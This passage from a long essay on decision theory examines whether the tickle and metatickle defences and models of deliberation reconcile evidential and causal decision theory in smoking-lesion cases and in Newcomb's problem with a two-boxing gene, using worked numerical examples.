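Smokers get cancer four times as often as non-smokers in the bottom row, but at the same rate in each of the other rows. For example, P(cancer | smoke and urge) = P(cancer | don't smoke and urge) = 0.9. The urge therefore screens off smoking from cancer. Someone who follows EDT and feels the urge now values smoking at −8 and not smoking at −9, so they should smoke. Someone who follows EDT and doesn't feel the urge, but would still mildly enjoy a cigarette, should also smoke, because they value smoking at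 0 and not smoking at −1.

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) explains that the tickle, or urge to smoke, lies on the causal path from the gene to smoking, so taking it into account has the same effect as taking the gene into account. This requires the gene to affect smoking only through the urge, as it does in the table, where seven in eight people with the urge smoke whether or not they have the gene. If the gene also made people more likely to give in to the urge, smoking would still be some evidence of the gene among people who felt it.

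Neal objects that if you can sense a tickle, you aren't in a real smoking lesion case, one that could help us decide between EDT and CDT. Defenders of EDT can agree, because they argue that the familiar story is not a counterexample. But a critic can then ask for a story without a tickle. Neal also wonders whether people apply CDT by intuition and add the tickle afterwards to keep causation out of their reasoning. That may be true of many people, and it would explain why the defence appeals most in cases where smoking already seemed fine, but it doesn't change the calculation behind the defence.

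### Eells's version for rational agents

A gene can influence a choice without producing an urge that the agent notices. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore argued, in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, that the fact that a rational agent has certain beliefs and desires can always serve as the tickle. He called this fact a metatickle. His central assumption, quoted by Huttegger (2023) in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, is that a common cause makes a rational person perform an act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best when he evaluates his options. Eells also assumed that the agent believes this.

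The two-boxing gene might, for example, make people care more about a sure $1,000, or make them doubt that the predictor is accurate. Some people with exactly your beliefs and desires carry the gene, but it has already had all the influence it can have on their choices by shaping those beliefs and desires. If everyone in this group is rational, the carriers will be no more inclined to take both boxes than the non-carriers. So once you know your own beliefs and desires, your choice gives you no further evidence about whether you carry the gene.

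Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lays out what the full defence assumes. A rational agent's choices depend only on their beliefs, desires and deliberation, and the agent knows this. The agent also knows those beliefs and desires well enough. Finally, the agent believes that when people fail to do what they have chosen, their slips are not biased in either direction. EDT evaluates acts rather than choices, so biased slips could make the act informative again even if the choice was not.

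The 1982 version also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, as Reichenbach required. Not every common cause does this. A snooker shot can send the red ball into one pocket and the white into another, and even if you know exactly how the player meant to strike the ball, seeing one drop is evidence about the other. In *Common causes and decision theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended EDT without this assumption and concluded that the theory presupposes something about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality. The change makes little difference to the case of the two-boxing gene, because whether a person has the gene settles what is in the opaque box. But it means critics have to attack the account of deliberation.

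The argument's last step also has a gap, because it doesn't follow that EDT agrees with CDT once the act is no longer evidence. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a filmgoer who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the stall has sold out. The cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is some left. The filmgoer is so suggestible that going to the stall would almost certainly result from the hidden signal, and would therefore be evidence of popcorn, so EDT recommends going. Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that repeated deliberation would eventually make the act uninformative, but by then the filmgoer would be nearly certain that there was popcorn and would still go. CDT recommends staying put because popcorn was so unlikely to begin with. Eells (1989), in *The popcorn problem*, denied that this was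 a genuine counterexample.

Whoever is right about the popcorn case, the gap doesn't arise in the boxes case. Going to the stall is better only if there is popcorn, whereas two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box holds. So once the choice is no longer evidence about the contents, EDT recommends taking both boxes, whatever the agent's credence about what the opaque box holds.

### A gene that acts between intention and deed

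Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the smoking case in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Even if you knew everything about your beliefs, desires and intentions, the act would still give you fresh evidence about the gene.

A two-boxing gene could work in the same way. Suppose that half of the 500 carriers and half of the 500 non-carriers intend to take both boxes, and the rest intend to take one. Among carriers who intend to take one box, 10% end up taking the transparent box too. Among non-carriers who intend to take both, 10% end up leaving the transparent box. Then 275 carriers and 225 non-carriers two-box, so 55% of two-boxers are carriers, compared with 45% of one-boxers. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $550,000 and two-boxing is worth $451,000.

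Ahmed replies, as Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, that the agent in such a case is really choosing between not smoking and trying to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The same reply works for the boxes. Exactly half of those who try to take both boxes are carriers, as are exactly half of those who try to take one. Trying to take both is worth $500,950 on average and trying to take one $500,050, so EDT recommends trying to take both. Schwarz thinks this is the right answer, and it seems fair to evaluate only what the agent controls.

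Eells and Sober gave a different answer, which Armendt quotes and criticises. They held that a rational agent should regard the direction of a slip as random, because there is no point in consulting a decision theory if you think your act will match your genes however you deliberate. In less extreme cases, they said, the more biased the slips are, the less point there is in consulting one, and the less EDT's bad advice counts against the theory. Armendt accepts this only for the extreme case. In the example above, people carry out their intentions at least 90% of the time, so deliberating well is obviously worthwhile, and EDT gives them bad advice if they apply it to acts.

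Redescribing the options has limits, however. A gene might influence which intention you form without acting through your beliefs or desires. Even trying to two-box would then be evidence that you carry the gene. Armendt imagines an otherwise rational agent who believes that, in a random 1% of problems, space aliens influence his choice in a way he can't detect beforehand. He can't rule out this influence in any given problem, but it would be absurd to say that decision theory doesn't apply to him.

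With Newcomb's prizes, an influence this small is enough to revive the conflict. Suppose everyone is otherwise equally likely to take one box or two, but the gene overrides the choice of 1% of carriers and makes them take both. Carriers then two-box 50.5% of the time and non-carriers 50%. Two-boxers are therefore half a percentage point more likely than one-boxers to be carriers. That is five times the difference required for EDT to recommend one-boxing, and introspection would not remove it.

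### Must a rational agent know what they want?

In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis agreed that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought that a decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may be unable to tell how strong their desires are, or may be influenced by something besides their desires when they choose. Eells saw some merit in this view. Sobel quotes him as saying that a decision theory should ideally apply to "less sophisticated agents" too.

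Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, because few people can weigh up every relevant causal relationship. He thinks we should compare the two theories in agents who can carry them out. This is reasonable in general but less convincing in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends two-boxing whether or not people know themselves well, while EDT recommends it only to those who do.

Huttegger also concedes that the defence can fail for a rational agent who believes a predictor knows more than they do about how they choose. He says that someone acts "with integrity" if their choice depends only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. A person who suspects a hidden influence doesn't see themselves as acting with integrity, and he thinks this puts them in an uncomfortable position whichever theory they follow. A causalist with this suspicion still takes both boxes,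 but can't be sure that their reasons caused the choice. The two-boxing gene case seems designed to produce this suspicion, because you have just heard that a DNA test predicts your choice and you may have no idea how.

Ahmed defends the self-knowledge assumption by citing Paul Horwich's argument that someone without full information about their own credences and utilities could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz calls this confused. EDT tells you to choose the act with the highest expected utility given your actual beliefs and desires. You can do that without knowing what they are, much as you can ride a bicycle without knowing how you balance. He also doesn't regard such cases as far-fetched, since many psychological theories hold that unknown desires drive much of what people do.

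Huttegger, borrowing a point from Stalnaker, suggests that the access can itself be unconscious, because if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. This makes the assumption easier to accept, but the tickle defence also requires that knowing your desire changes your credence that you have the gene. If the desire affects how you rank your options but not what you believe about your genes, the act remains as informative as it was.

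### Refraining for the sake of the evidence

Another of Ahmed's arguments relies on a weaker kind of self-knowledge. Suppose that, according to EDT, you should not smoke. Suppose also that you know smoking would be worse news than not smoking, and that you know this will be your reason if you refrain. When you refrain, you learn something about your attitude to decisions, namely that bad news can put you off smoking, but nothing about whether you have the gene. So refraining is no evidence that you lack it, which contradicts the supposition that smoking would be worse news.

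A forum post, *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, reaches a similar conclusion more informally. Not smoking because you can't stand tobacco is good news about your cancer risk. If you enjoy smoking and quit only to avoid cancer, the news is neutral, because people who quit for that reason get cancer as often as lifelong smokers do.

Both arguments are meant to show that no case could meet Nozick's requirement about decisions made for the sake of the evidence. They succeed if the gene doesn't affect how much such evidence influences people's decisions, which may well be true of a gene for an ordinary craving. But if people with the gene were less likely to be put off by bad news, being put off would be a sign of not having the gene. Schwarz constructed such a case, though he wasn't sure he followed all of Ahmed's reasoning.

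### Smoking Lesion 2

In his version, you believe that a gene causes cancer and separately causes an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. People without it have only a weak desire to smoke, or none. You lack the gene but don't know it, because you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. You slightly prefer smoking to not smoking, but you care much more about avoiding cancer.

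Let smoking be worth 20 to people with the gene and 1 to you, and let cancer cost 10 to everyone. People with the gene smoke, because smoking with cancer is worth 10 to them and avoiding both is worth 0. They would do so whether they followed EDT or CDT. If people like you rarely smoke, smoking would make you nearly certain that you have the gene, and not smoking would make you certain that you lack it. Under EDT, smoking is therefore worth about −9 to you and not smoking is worth 0, so it is better to refrain. Under CDT, it is better to smoke, because smoking adds 1 whether or not you have the gene.

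Since you don't have the gene, you would have been safe either way, and you give up a small pleasure by following EDT. You can't estimate your chance of having the gene from your preferences, because you don't know them. Refraining for the sake of the evidence is still excellent evidence that you don't have the gene, because nobody with it would refrain for that reason. Smoking Lesion 2 therefore meets both requirements that Nozick couldn't get the scholar example to meet.

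The case escapes Ahmed's second argument because you don't know that smoking is bad news given your own desires. If you had the overwhelming desire, a future with cigarettes and cancer would be good news. Schwarz guesses that Ahmed might call the case unrealistic for this reason, but replies that it doesn't have to be realistic. If we can coherently imagine a case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice, that is a problem for the theory. But he isn't entirely sure that this case is coherent.

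### Robots that don't know their own preferences

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* makes the ignorance more precise. (To steelman an argument is to state it in its strongest form.) Demski complains that the usual story is ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more. If they all followed EDT, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

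In the new version, each robot has two parts. One holds the robot's beliefs and has no information about what the robot wants. The other combines those beliefs with the robot's utilities and picks an act. The first part can't observe the second, which blocks the tickle defence because the robot can't learn the preferences it acts on by introspection.

Half of the robots love smoking and gain 10 from it. The other half lose 1 if they smoke, the cost of buying something to smoke. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys every one of them, whether or not they smoke. Each destroyed robot loses 100. The robots know all this but can't see the list. A smoke-lover gets −90 by smoking and −100 by abstaining, so under CDT smoke-lovers should smoke.

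Now suppose that the robots follow EDT, except that each occasionally smokes at random. The smoke-lovers can't all smoke on purpose, because smoking would then show almost for certain that a robot was on the list, and they would prefer to abstain. They also can't smoke only at random, because smoking would then reveal nothing, and they would prefer to smoke. A commenter calculated that the balance between the two, with equal numbers of each type, is for smoke-lovers to smoke about one and a half times as often as the random rate. If the random rate is 1%, they smoke about 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. Destruction has a utility of -100 and smoking has a utility of 10, so the extra 10 percentage points of risk exactly cancel the pleasure of smoking. Nearly all the smoke-lovers therefore abstain,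 even though the hunter still destroys them.

Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but considers it a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. The replies to *Smoking Lesion Steelman* raise a harder problem. A smoke-loving robot that follows EDT calculates how likely it is to be indifferent to smoking, but uses a smoke-lover's utilities even for the case in which it is indifferent. One commenter argues that this is the mistake, and that the robot should evaluate each case using the utilities it would have in that case.

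On that method, all the robots do the same calculation and make the same choice, whatever their type, so their choice is no evidence of their type. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, and abstaining is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50. EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

The same commenter used the robots' ignorance to argue against CDT. In the commenter's version, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed, −90 to a smoke-lover that isn't, and −100 to every other robot, while abstaining is worth 0. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and has a credence of 0.5 in each type values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it smokes. Another commenter defended CDT's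 caution, arguing that the robot doesn't know its type and shouldn't act as if it did.

Smoking Lesion 2 has the same peculiarity. You value smoking with the gene at −9, although if you had the gene you would value it at 10. It is hard to say whether this is a mistake. Decision theories normally apply your actual utilities to every possibility, including those in which you want something else. But here the possibility concerns what you want now, and the calculation uses your current desires, which you are supposed to be unable to know. Both cases show that the tickle defence depends on self-knowledge. They are weaker evidence that EDT gives bad advice, because part of the problem may come from how they separate an agent's preferences from its beliefs.

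### What the defence costs a one-boxer

Many people who favour EDT want to smoke in the lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence helps them justify smoking, but it doesn't distinguish a gene that causes cancer from a gene that a predictor reads.

Suppose the two-boxing gene works by producing a noticeable pull towards the transparent box. In the population of 1,000, 480 of the 500 carriers feel this pull, and no non-carriers do. The totals are the same as before.

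| | Two-boxers | Carriers among them | One-boxers | Carriers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the pull | 448 | 448 (100%) | 32 | 32 (100%) |
| Don't feel it | 52 | 2 (3.8%) | 468 | 18 (3.8%) |
| Total | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

If you feel the pull, you know the opaque box is empty, and EDT recommends taking the $1,000. If you don't feel it, under EDT the expected value of one-boxing is about $961,500 and that of two-boxing is about $962,500. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing to everyone, although one-boxers as a whole average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

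Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT, but a committed one-boxer can't. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* claims that reasoning about why you refrain could never justify two-boxing, though it can when the predictor reads a gene. If the gene doesn't influence whether people care about evidence, people who one-box for the sake of the evidence are carriers as often as anyone else, so their choice is no better news than two-boxing.

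An evidentialist could keep the case for one-boxing by saying that the gene works in a way introspection can't detect. The gene then couldn't work by making the argument for two-boxing seem convincing, if you can notice that you are convinced. And if introspection can't detect the gene's effect, an evidentialist who one-boxes has to explain why they would still smoke when the cancer gene's effect is undetectable too.

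Newcomb's problem and the smoking case still differ in how much evidence the tickle has to remove. Suppose that, among the people in the table who don't feel the pull, one carrier switches to two-boxing and one non-carrier switches to one-boxing. Carriers now make up 3 of the 52 two-boxers (5.8%) and 17 of the 468 one-boxers (3.6%). With Newcomb's prizes, this difference is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing again, since the expected payoff is about $964,000 for one-boxing and $943,000 for two-boxing. With the textbook's values for smoking, the difference in cancer risk would have to exceed 10 percentage points before EDT recommended against smoking.

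An evidentialist whose self-knowledge is good but imperfect could therefore smoke and take one box without inconsistency. This combination depends entirely on the stakes. They would take both boxes if the transparent box held $25,000, and they would give up smoking if they thought cancer was a thousand times worse than missing a cigarette.

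## Can deliberation reveal the property before you choose?

The tickle defence assumes that a rational agent knows their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger complains that its early defenders were cavalier about where this knowledge comes from. One possible source is deliberation. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz points out that when you work out what you should do, you learn something about what you will do, and this can change what you should do.

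Let p be your credence that you will two-box. In the running example, your credence that you are a carrier is 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p). If you start undecided, with p at 0.5, your credence that you are a carrier is also 0.5. You then calculate that one-boxing has the higher value under EDT. If you know that you follow EDT, you become more confident that you will one-box. Suppose p falls to 0.2. Your credence that you are a carrier falls to 0.26, so you have learned something about your genes just by thinking about the boxes. The new credences may change the values of the two acts, which may change p again, and the process continues until the credences and values stop changing.

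### Acting on your final beliefs

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the standard statement of EDT, thought that deliberation could reconcile the theory with two-boxing. He argued in 1981 that people act on their "final credence and desirability functions", not on the ones they had when they started thinking. At first, your choice would be evidence of whether you are a carrier. By the end, you know the beliefs and desires you are about to act on, and Jeffrey thought that the act would then be no further evidence of whether you are a carrier.

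He turned this idea into a rule, which Sobel quotes: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." A decision is ratifiable if, supposing you have made it, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else. Suppose you have decided to one-box, so your credence that you are a carrier is 0.1. Taking one box is worth $900,000, but switching to both would be worth $901,000, provided the switch itself is no evidence about the gene. The decision to one-box is therefore not ratifiable. If you have decided to two-box, your credence is 0.9. Taking both boxes is worth $101,000 and taking one $100,000, so this decision is ratifiable.

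Jeffrey had given up the ratifiability rule by 1983 because van Fraassen pointed out that a person can decide on one act and perform another. If carriers are more likely than non-carriers to take the transparent box at the last moment, then taking it is bad news even after you have decided to one-box, and one-boxing can become ratifiable.

A later chapter, Jeffrey's *Decision*, models how the evidence might fade during deliberation. You and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which contains tickets marked 1 and 2 in an unknown proportion. Your ticket determines how many boxes you take, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it draws a 2. At first you consider every proportion equally likely, so your credence that the box is empty is two thirds if you two-box and one third if you one-box. As you deliberate, you become convinced that nearly all the tickets have the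 same number, and your draw tells you less and less about the urn. EDT starts to favour two-boxing once the two credences differ by less than 0.001. By then you are about 99.9% sure which ticket you will draw.

But in this model, you don't necessarily expect to do what you prefer. You could become convinced that nearly every ticket is marked 1, and so be 99.9% sure that you will one-box even though you prefer to two-box.

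### Skyrms's rule

Brian Skyrms had already proposed a rule that connects the two. As Harper (1993) explains in *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms represents indecision as a probability for each act. An act's probability may rise only if that act is worth more than the agent's current mixture of acts. For an evidentialist choosing between one box and two, the probability of two-boxing, p, rises when V(two-box) is greater than V(one-box), falls when it is smaller, and stays the same when they are equal. Huttegger explains that an agent who treats the present values as the best estimate of the final ones should expect to choose whichever act currently has the higher value, which is the reasoning behind the rule.

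A causalist who deliberates by the same rule, but with CDT's values, always ends up two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every stage, so p rises to 1. As it does, the causalist's credence of being a carrier rises to 0.9, which is unwelcome news but doesn't change the $1,000 difference.

For an evidentialist, the result depends on the gap between P(carrier | two-box) and P(carrier | one-box). One-boxing is ahead by the gap times $1,000,000, minus $1,000. If the gap stays at 0.8, one-boxing is always ahead by $799,000, and p falls to 0. The agent's credence of being a carrier falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but only because they have noticed which way they are leaning, and their choice is still as informative as it was at the start.

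Eells and Jeffrey expected the gap to shrink as the agent learned about their own attitudes. Skyrms represented this by making the gap fall smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. A simple formula that does this is

gap = 0.8 × 4p(1 − p)

The gap is 0.8 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. It gives these values:

| p (credence that you will two-box) | Gap | Act with the higher value under EDT |
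|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One-boxing, by $799,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | One-boxing, by $287,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | One-boxing, by about $30,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | One-boxing, by about $2,200 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | Neither |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Two-boxing, by about $680 |

An agent who starts at 0.5 leans towards one box until p reaches about 0.0003. This point is stable, because if p fell below it, two-boxing would become more valuable and p would rise again. The formula is symmetrical, so the values also balance at about 0.9997, but that point is unstable. Between the two points one-boxing is more valuable, so anyone who starts there ends up almost sure of one-boxing but, in a phrase of Skyrms's that Huttegger quotes, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Above 0.9997 two-boxing is more valuable, so only people who start out more than 99.97% sure that they will two-box end up certain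 of it.

The problem remains when the stakes are smaller. With the textbook's values for smoking, EDT's threshold is 10 percentage points. If the gap in cancer risk starts at 60 points and shrinks in the same way, the stable point is about 0.044, which leaves the agent roughly 96% sure of not smoking.

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, suggests that such a state of indecision might be a distinct psychological state in which some chancy process below the level of reasoning selects the act, or it might be only the agent's uncertainty about what they will do. Either way, Schwarz holds that the acts must look equally attractive if the indecision is rational. EDT therefore permits both acts at the stable point, whereas CDT forbids one-boxing, so the theories still disagree.

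Eells replied in 1984 by changing the rule. His agents feel an urgency to act that drives them out of indecision late in deliberation, and he argued that they would end up two-boxing. Huttegger objects that impatience isn't part of EDT, so the result is a new theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would favour two boxes. In the example above, someone in a hurry who is 99.97% sure they will one-box would seem more likely to do so.

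### Thinking past the balance point

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule but rejects the assumption that the gap depends on p. You could know everything relevant about your attitudes and still be undecided. You could also be nearly certain what you will do before you have finished thinking. Skyrms's agent stops at 0.0003 even though the choice still carries evidence, and Huttegger sees no reason why a rational agent should stop there. In his model, the gap shrinks as deliberation continues, however p changes, and stays at zero if it gets there.

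Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves in each round of thought. One-boxing is ahead by $799,000 at the start and by $399,000 after one round, so p falls. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016, and one-boxing is ahead by $563. After ten it is about 0.0008, and two-boxing is ahead by $219. From then on p rises, and it approaches 1 if the agent keeps deliberating. The agent passes the point where the values balance without settling there, because the gap is still shrinking.

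An agent who first moves towards one-boxing can take much longer to move back towards two-boxing. Suppose the odds of two-boxing rise or fall at a percentage rate proportional to the difference in value between the options, while the gap shrinks smoothly by half each round. The early pull towards one box is hundreds of times stronger than the later pull towards two, which is at most $1,000. The agent would need about 1,150 rounds to return to even odds, and would still lean towards one box if they had to choose after 50. Huttegger deliberately ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, so his evidentialists agree with causalists only if they can think for long enough.

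They may also never find out whether they are carriers. In the simplest version of the model, the predictor is always equally accurate for both choices, and the agent ends up certain that they will two-box, with a credence of 0.5 that the million is there. Huttegger calls the 0.5 an artefact of that assumption. If the agent's credences in the million given each act can vary separately, those credences can converge on any shared value, and on one further assumption the agent becomes certain that the box is empty. Deliberation only has to make the choice uninformative, and it can do that without revealing the property.

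If a gene only makes people more likely to choose an act, noticing that you are leaning towards the act is weak evidence that you have the gene. Jeffrey gives figures for Fisher's suggestion about smoking. Suppose 90% of smokers with a bad gene variant continue to smoke, compared with 50% of those with the good one. The bad variant brings a 20% risk of cancer and the good one a 1% risk, and your initial credence that you have the bad one is 0.3. Your risk is then about 9.3% if you continue and 2.5% if you quit. Both figures would become 20% if you learned that you had the bad variant, and 1% if you learned that you had the good one. But as Jeffrey says, this change would come from factual information about the gene, not from your decision. With the conditional probabilities unchanged, even certainty that you will continue would raise your credence in the bad variant only to about 0.44. For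 deliberation to make the two risks equal, it must tell you more than which act you are leaning towards. The obvious candidate is how the gene has affected your beliefs and desires.

### When some evidence remains

Deliberation may cycle without closing the gap between EDT and CDT. It may also fail to close the gap for someone who suspects a hidden influence on their choices. Huttegger argues that the two theories still conflict only for people who don't expect to be fully effective as agents, which includes someone with this suspicion.

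EDT favours two-boxing once the gap falls below 0.001, but the gene that overrides the choices of 1% of carriers leaves a gap of about 0.005 however long the agent reflects. EDT would still favour one-boxing by about $4,000, so p would fall to 0. If the transparent box held $10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.01 and the agent would two-box.

A different difficulty arises if the predictor is never wrong, because deliberation then cannot coherently shrink the gap. Suppose every carrier two-boxes and no non-carrier does. The gap is 1, and you give zero credence to two-boxing and finding the million. To shrink the gap, you would have to start believing that the prediction might be wrong. But then someone could take a bet that pays $1 if the prediction is wrong from you for nothing, while you thought it was worthless, and sell it back to you once you thought it was worth something. You would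 lose money whatever happened. Coherent credences must therefore leave the gap at 1, so one-boxing stays ahead by $999,000 for as long as you are undecided.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, used this kind of reasoning to prove that if the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, no coherent model of deliberation can bring EDT and CDT into agreement from every starting point. The proof uses a "nice demon" that rewards you for doing what it predicted. You get 1 for the first act and 2 for the second if the demon predicted your choice, and nothing otherwise. You are certain that its prediction is right. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout, but once you have settled on the first, CDT values them at 1 and 0. Skyrms allowed that a defender of Jeffrey's programme might rule out such starting beliefs for certain kinds of rational agent. For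 the two-boxing gene, this would mean ruling out a test that never fails.

### An act you have already ruled out

Ahmed suggests that someone who didn't know about their desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating. As they decided to smoke, they would become confident that they were going to. This would reveal the desire, so smoking would provide no further evidence. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz replies that this can't work. Before you are certain that you will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once you are certain, smoking tells you nothing new, so it is no longer bad news. But by then you have made up your mind, and the value of not smoking is undefined. EDT calculates that value from P(cancer | don't smoke), which requires dividing by the probability that you don't smoke, now zero.

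Being nearly certain of your choice can make the evidence it provides look weaker than it is. Suppose the gap stays at 0.8 and you are 99.9% sure that you will two-box. Your credence that you are a carrier is already 0.8992, so two-boxing would raise it only to 0.9, but one-boxing would lower it to 0.1. EDT still favours one-boxing by $799,000 because it compares the two acts with each other.

Skyrms had also noticed that the rejected act's value becomes undefined. He proposed comparing the values that the acts approach as the agent nears certainty. In the example with the shrinking gap, two-boxing's advantage approaches $1,000 as p approaches 1, so EDT and CDT agree in the limit. With a fixed gap, one-boxing stays $799,000 ahead however close p gets to 1, so certainty about the act isn't enough to make the theories agree.

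Huttegger's model is less vulnerable, because the gap can close while the agent is undecided and both values are still defined. Huttegger must still answer Schwarz by explaining why smoking would stop being bad news at that stage. He says that the agent has learned about their own attitudes, but this brings back the dispute over whether rational agents must know their own desires.

Agents who know themselves very well may face the problem of undefined values from the start. Skyrms shows that someone who already knows they will choose the act with the highest expected utility under CDT must give one-boxing a probability of zero. An evidentialist who could foresee that Huttegger's process ends in two-boxing would have no reason to start with a probability of 0.5 for one-boxing. If they were certain of the result, the value of one-boxing under EDT would be undefined.

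### Problems with no stable choice

Saira Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends Huttegger's model to unstable problems, in which each act starts to look worse as you lean towards it. In Death in Damascus, which comes from Gibbard and Harper, Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down either Damascus or Aleppo, and he is a reliable predictor of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version, surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing costs 1. EDT's values are

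V(stay) = 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | stay)

V(flee) = 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | flee)

The two are equal when the probabilities add up to 0.9. Tereza prefers to stay if they add up to more and to flee if they add up to less.

In Huttegger's model, the two probabilities move towards each other as Tereza deliberates, but he doesn't specify how. Khan argues that they should plausibly meet in the middle, since both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust. One then rises by as much as the other falls, so their sum stays the same. If Death is right 99% of the time about both people who stay and people who flee, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, and Tereza ends up certain of staying. If he were right about only 85% of those who flee, the sum would be 0.86 and she would end up certain of fleeing. EDT gives the same answers before any deliberation, so deliberating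 makes her choice uninformative but doesn't change it.

A causalist deliberating about the same problem can settle on a probability of fleeing slightly below a half. Huttegger's evidentialist could match this only if the probabilities followed a different path and converged at exactly the right moment, which Khan considers contrived. The result depends on where the agent starts, so the model has no resolute answer for unstable problems. Khan extends this point to other cases with the same mathematical structure, including some by Andy Egan in which choosing an act is evidence that it will do harm.

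Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because the balance depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their sum. Any process that shrinks the difference to zero eventually brings it below 0.001, whatever path the probabilities take. Khan therefore confirms that Huttegger's agents take both boxes. But this agreement with CDT comes partly from the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, so it only weakly supports the idea that deliberation reconciles the two theories in general.

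## What should you do if you can learn whether you have the property?

A DNA test could tell you whether you carry the two-boxing gene, even though thinking about the boxes may never do so. Suppose that before you choose, a clinic gives you a test that is never wrong. Whatever the result, you then know what is in the opaque box, and two-boxing gets you $1,000 more. CDT recommends two-boxing, as it did before the test. EDT now recommends it too, because once you know your status, your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents.

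Once you learn whether you have the property, you no longer face Newcomb's problem by Neal's definition, because what you learned bears on whether the prediction was right. If you know you have the property, you are certain that the prediction was right if you two-box and wrong if you one-box.

The test has to be extremely accurate to have this effect on EDT. Suppose it misclassifies 1 in 1,000 carriers and 1 in 1,000 non-carriers, and it identifies you as a carrier. Your credence that you carry the gene is then 0.999. If the gene still affects your choice as it did in the running example, one-boxing would lower that credence to about 0.991 and two-boxing would raise it to about 0.9999. EDT values one-boxing at about $8,900 and two-boxing at about $1,100, so it recommends one-boxing even though, before you choose, you are 99.9% sure that the opaque box is empty. EDT switches to two-boxing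 only when the error rate falls below about 1 in 8,900.

### When both boxes are transparent

Seeing the money has the same effect as learning your status. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, but the predictor has still filled them based on what it expected you to do. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that you should take both boxes, because this guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one. EDT and CDT both recommend this.

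Schwarz found that few of the students in an undergraduate class who one-boxed in the original problem were evidentialists. Many of them argued from the advantages of being committed to one box, and after some discussion they agreed that this reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

The variant also makes "Why ain'cha rich?" an objection to evidentialists. As Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out, followers of EDT and CDT both act in the way associated with being poor. If a predictor foresees that you would take both boxes on seeing the million, it leaves the million out, so most people who see the million would leave the $1,000 behind.

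This argument for commitment is much weaker when the predictor reads a gene. Your genes were fixed before you could commit to anything, so no commitment can affect whether the million is in the box. A non-carrier who learns their status and takes both boxes has lost nothing by being disposed to do so.

Some sympathisers with EDT would still like it to ignore such news. *Can you control the past?* tentatively suggests that attractive versions of EDT require following the policy you would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what you now know. The most immediate objection, which the essay acknowledges, is that this can mean choosing a lower payoff when you know exactly what the payoffs are. For example, an agent who had wanted to commit to one-boxing before the DNA test would still take only the opaque box after learning that they were a carrier, knowing that it was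 empty.

### What informed people can win

A non-carrier who hears the result can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, as 50 people in the running example did without knowing their status. This is possible because the gene only makes two-boxing more likely. If it fixed everyone's choice, informed or not, every non-carrier would one-box even after hearing the result, and nobody would ever collect $1,001,000. (Whether such people would have anything left to decide is a separate question.)

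Suppose the gene doesn't affect the choices of people who know whether they carry it, and all 1,000 people learn their status and two-box. The 500 carriers win $1,000 each and the 500 non-carriers $1,001,000, for an average of $501,000. Half of these two-boxers are carriers, the same proportion as in the whole population, so two-boxing is no longer a sign of the gene. The predictor's accuracy falls from 90% among uninformed people to 50%.

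The uninformed people averaged $500,500 because 500 of them did not take the transparent box. Telling everyone their status therefore raises the average by $500 and leaves nobody worse off.

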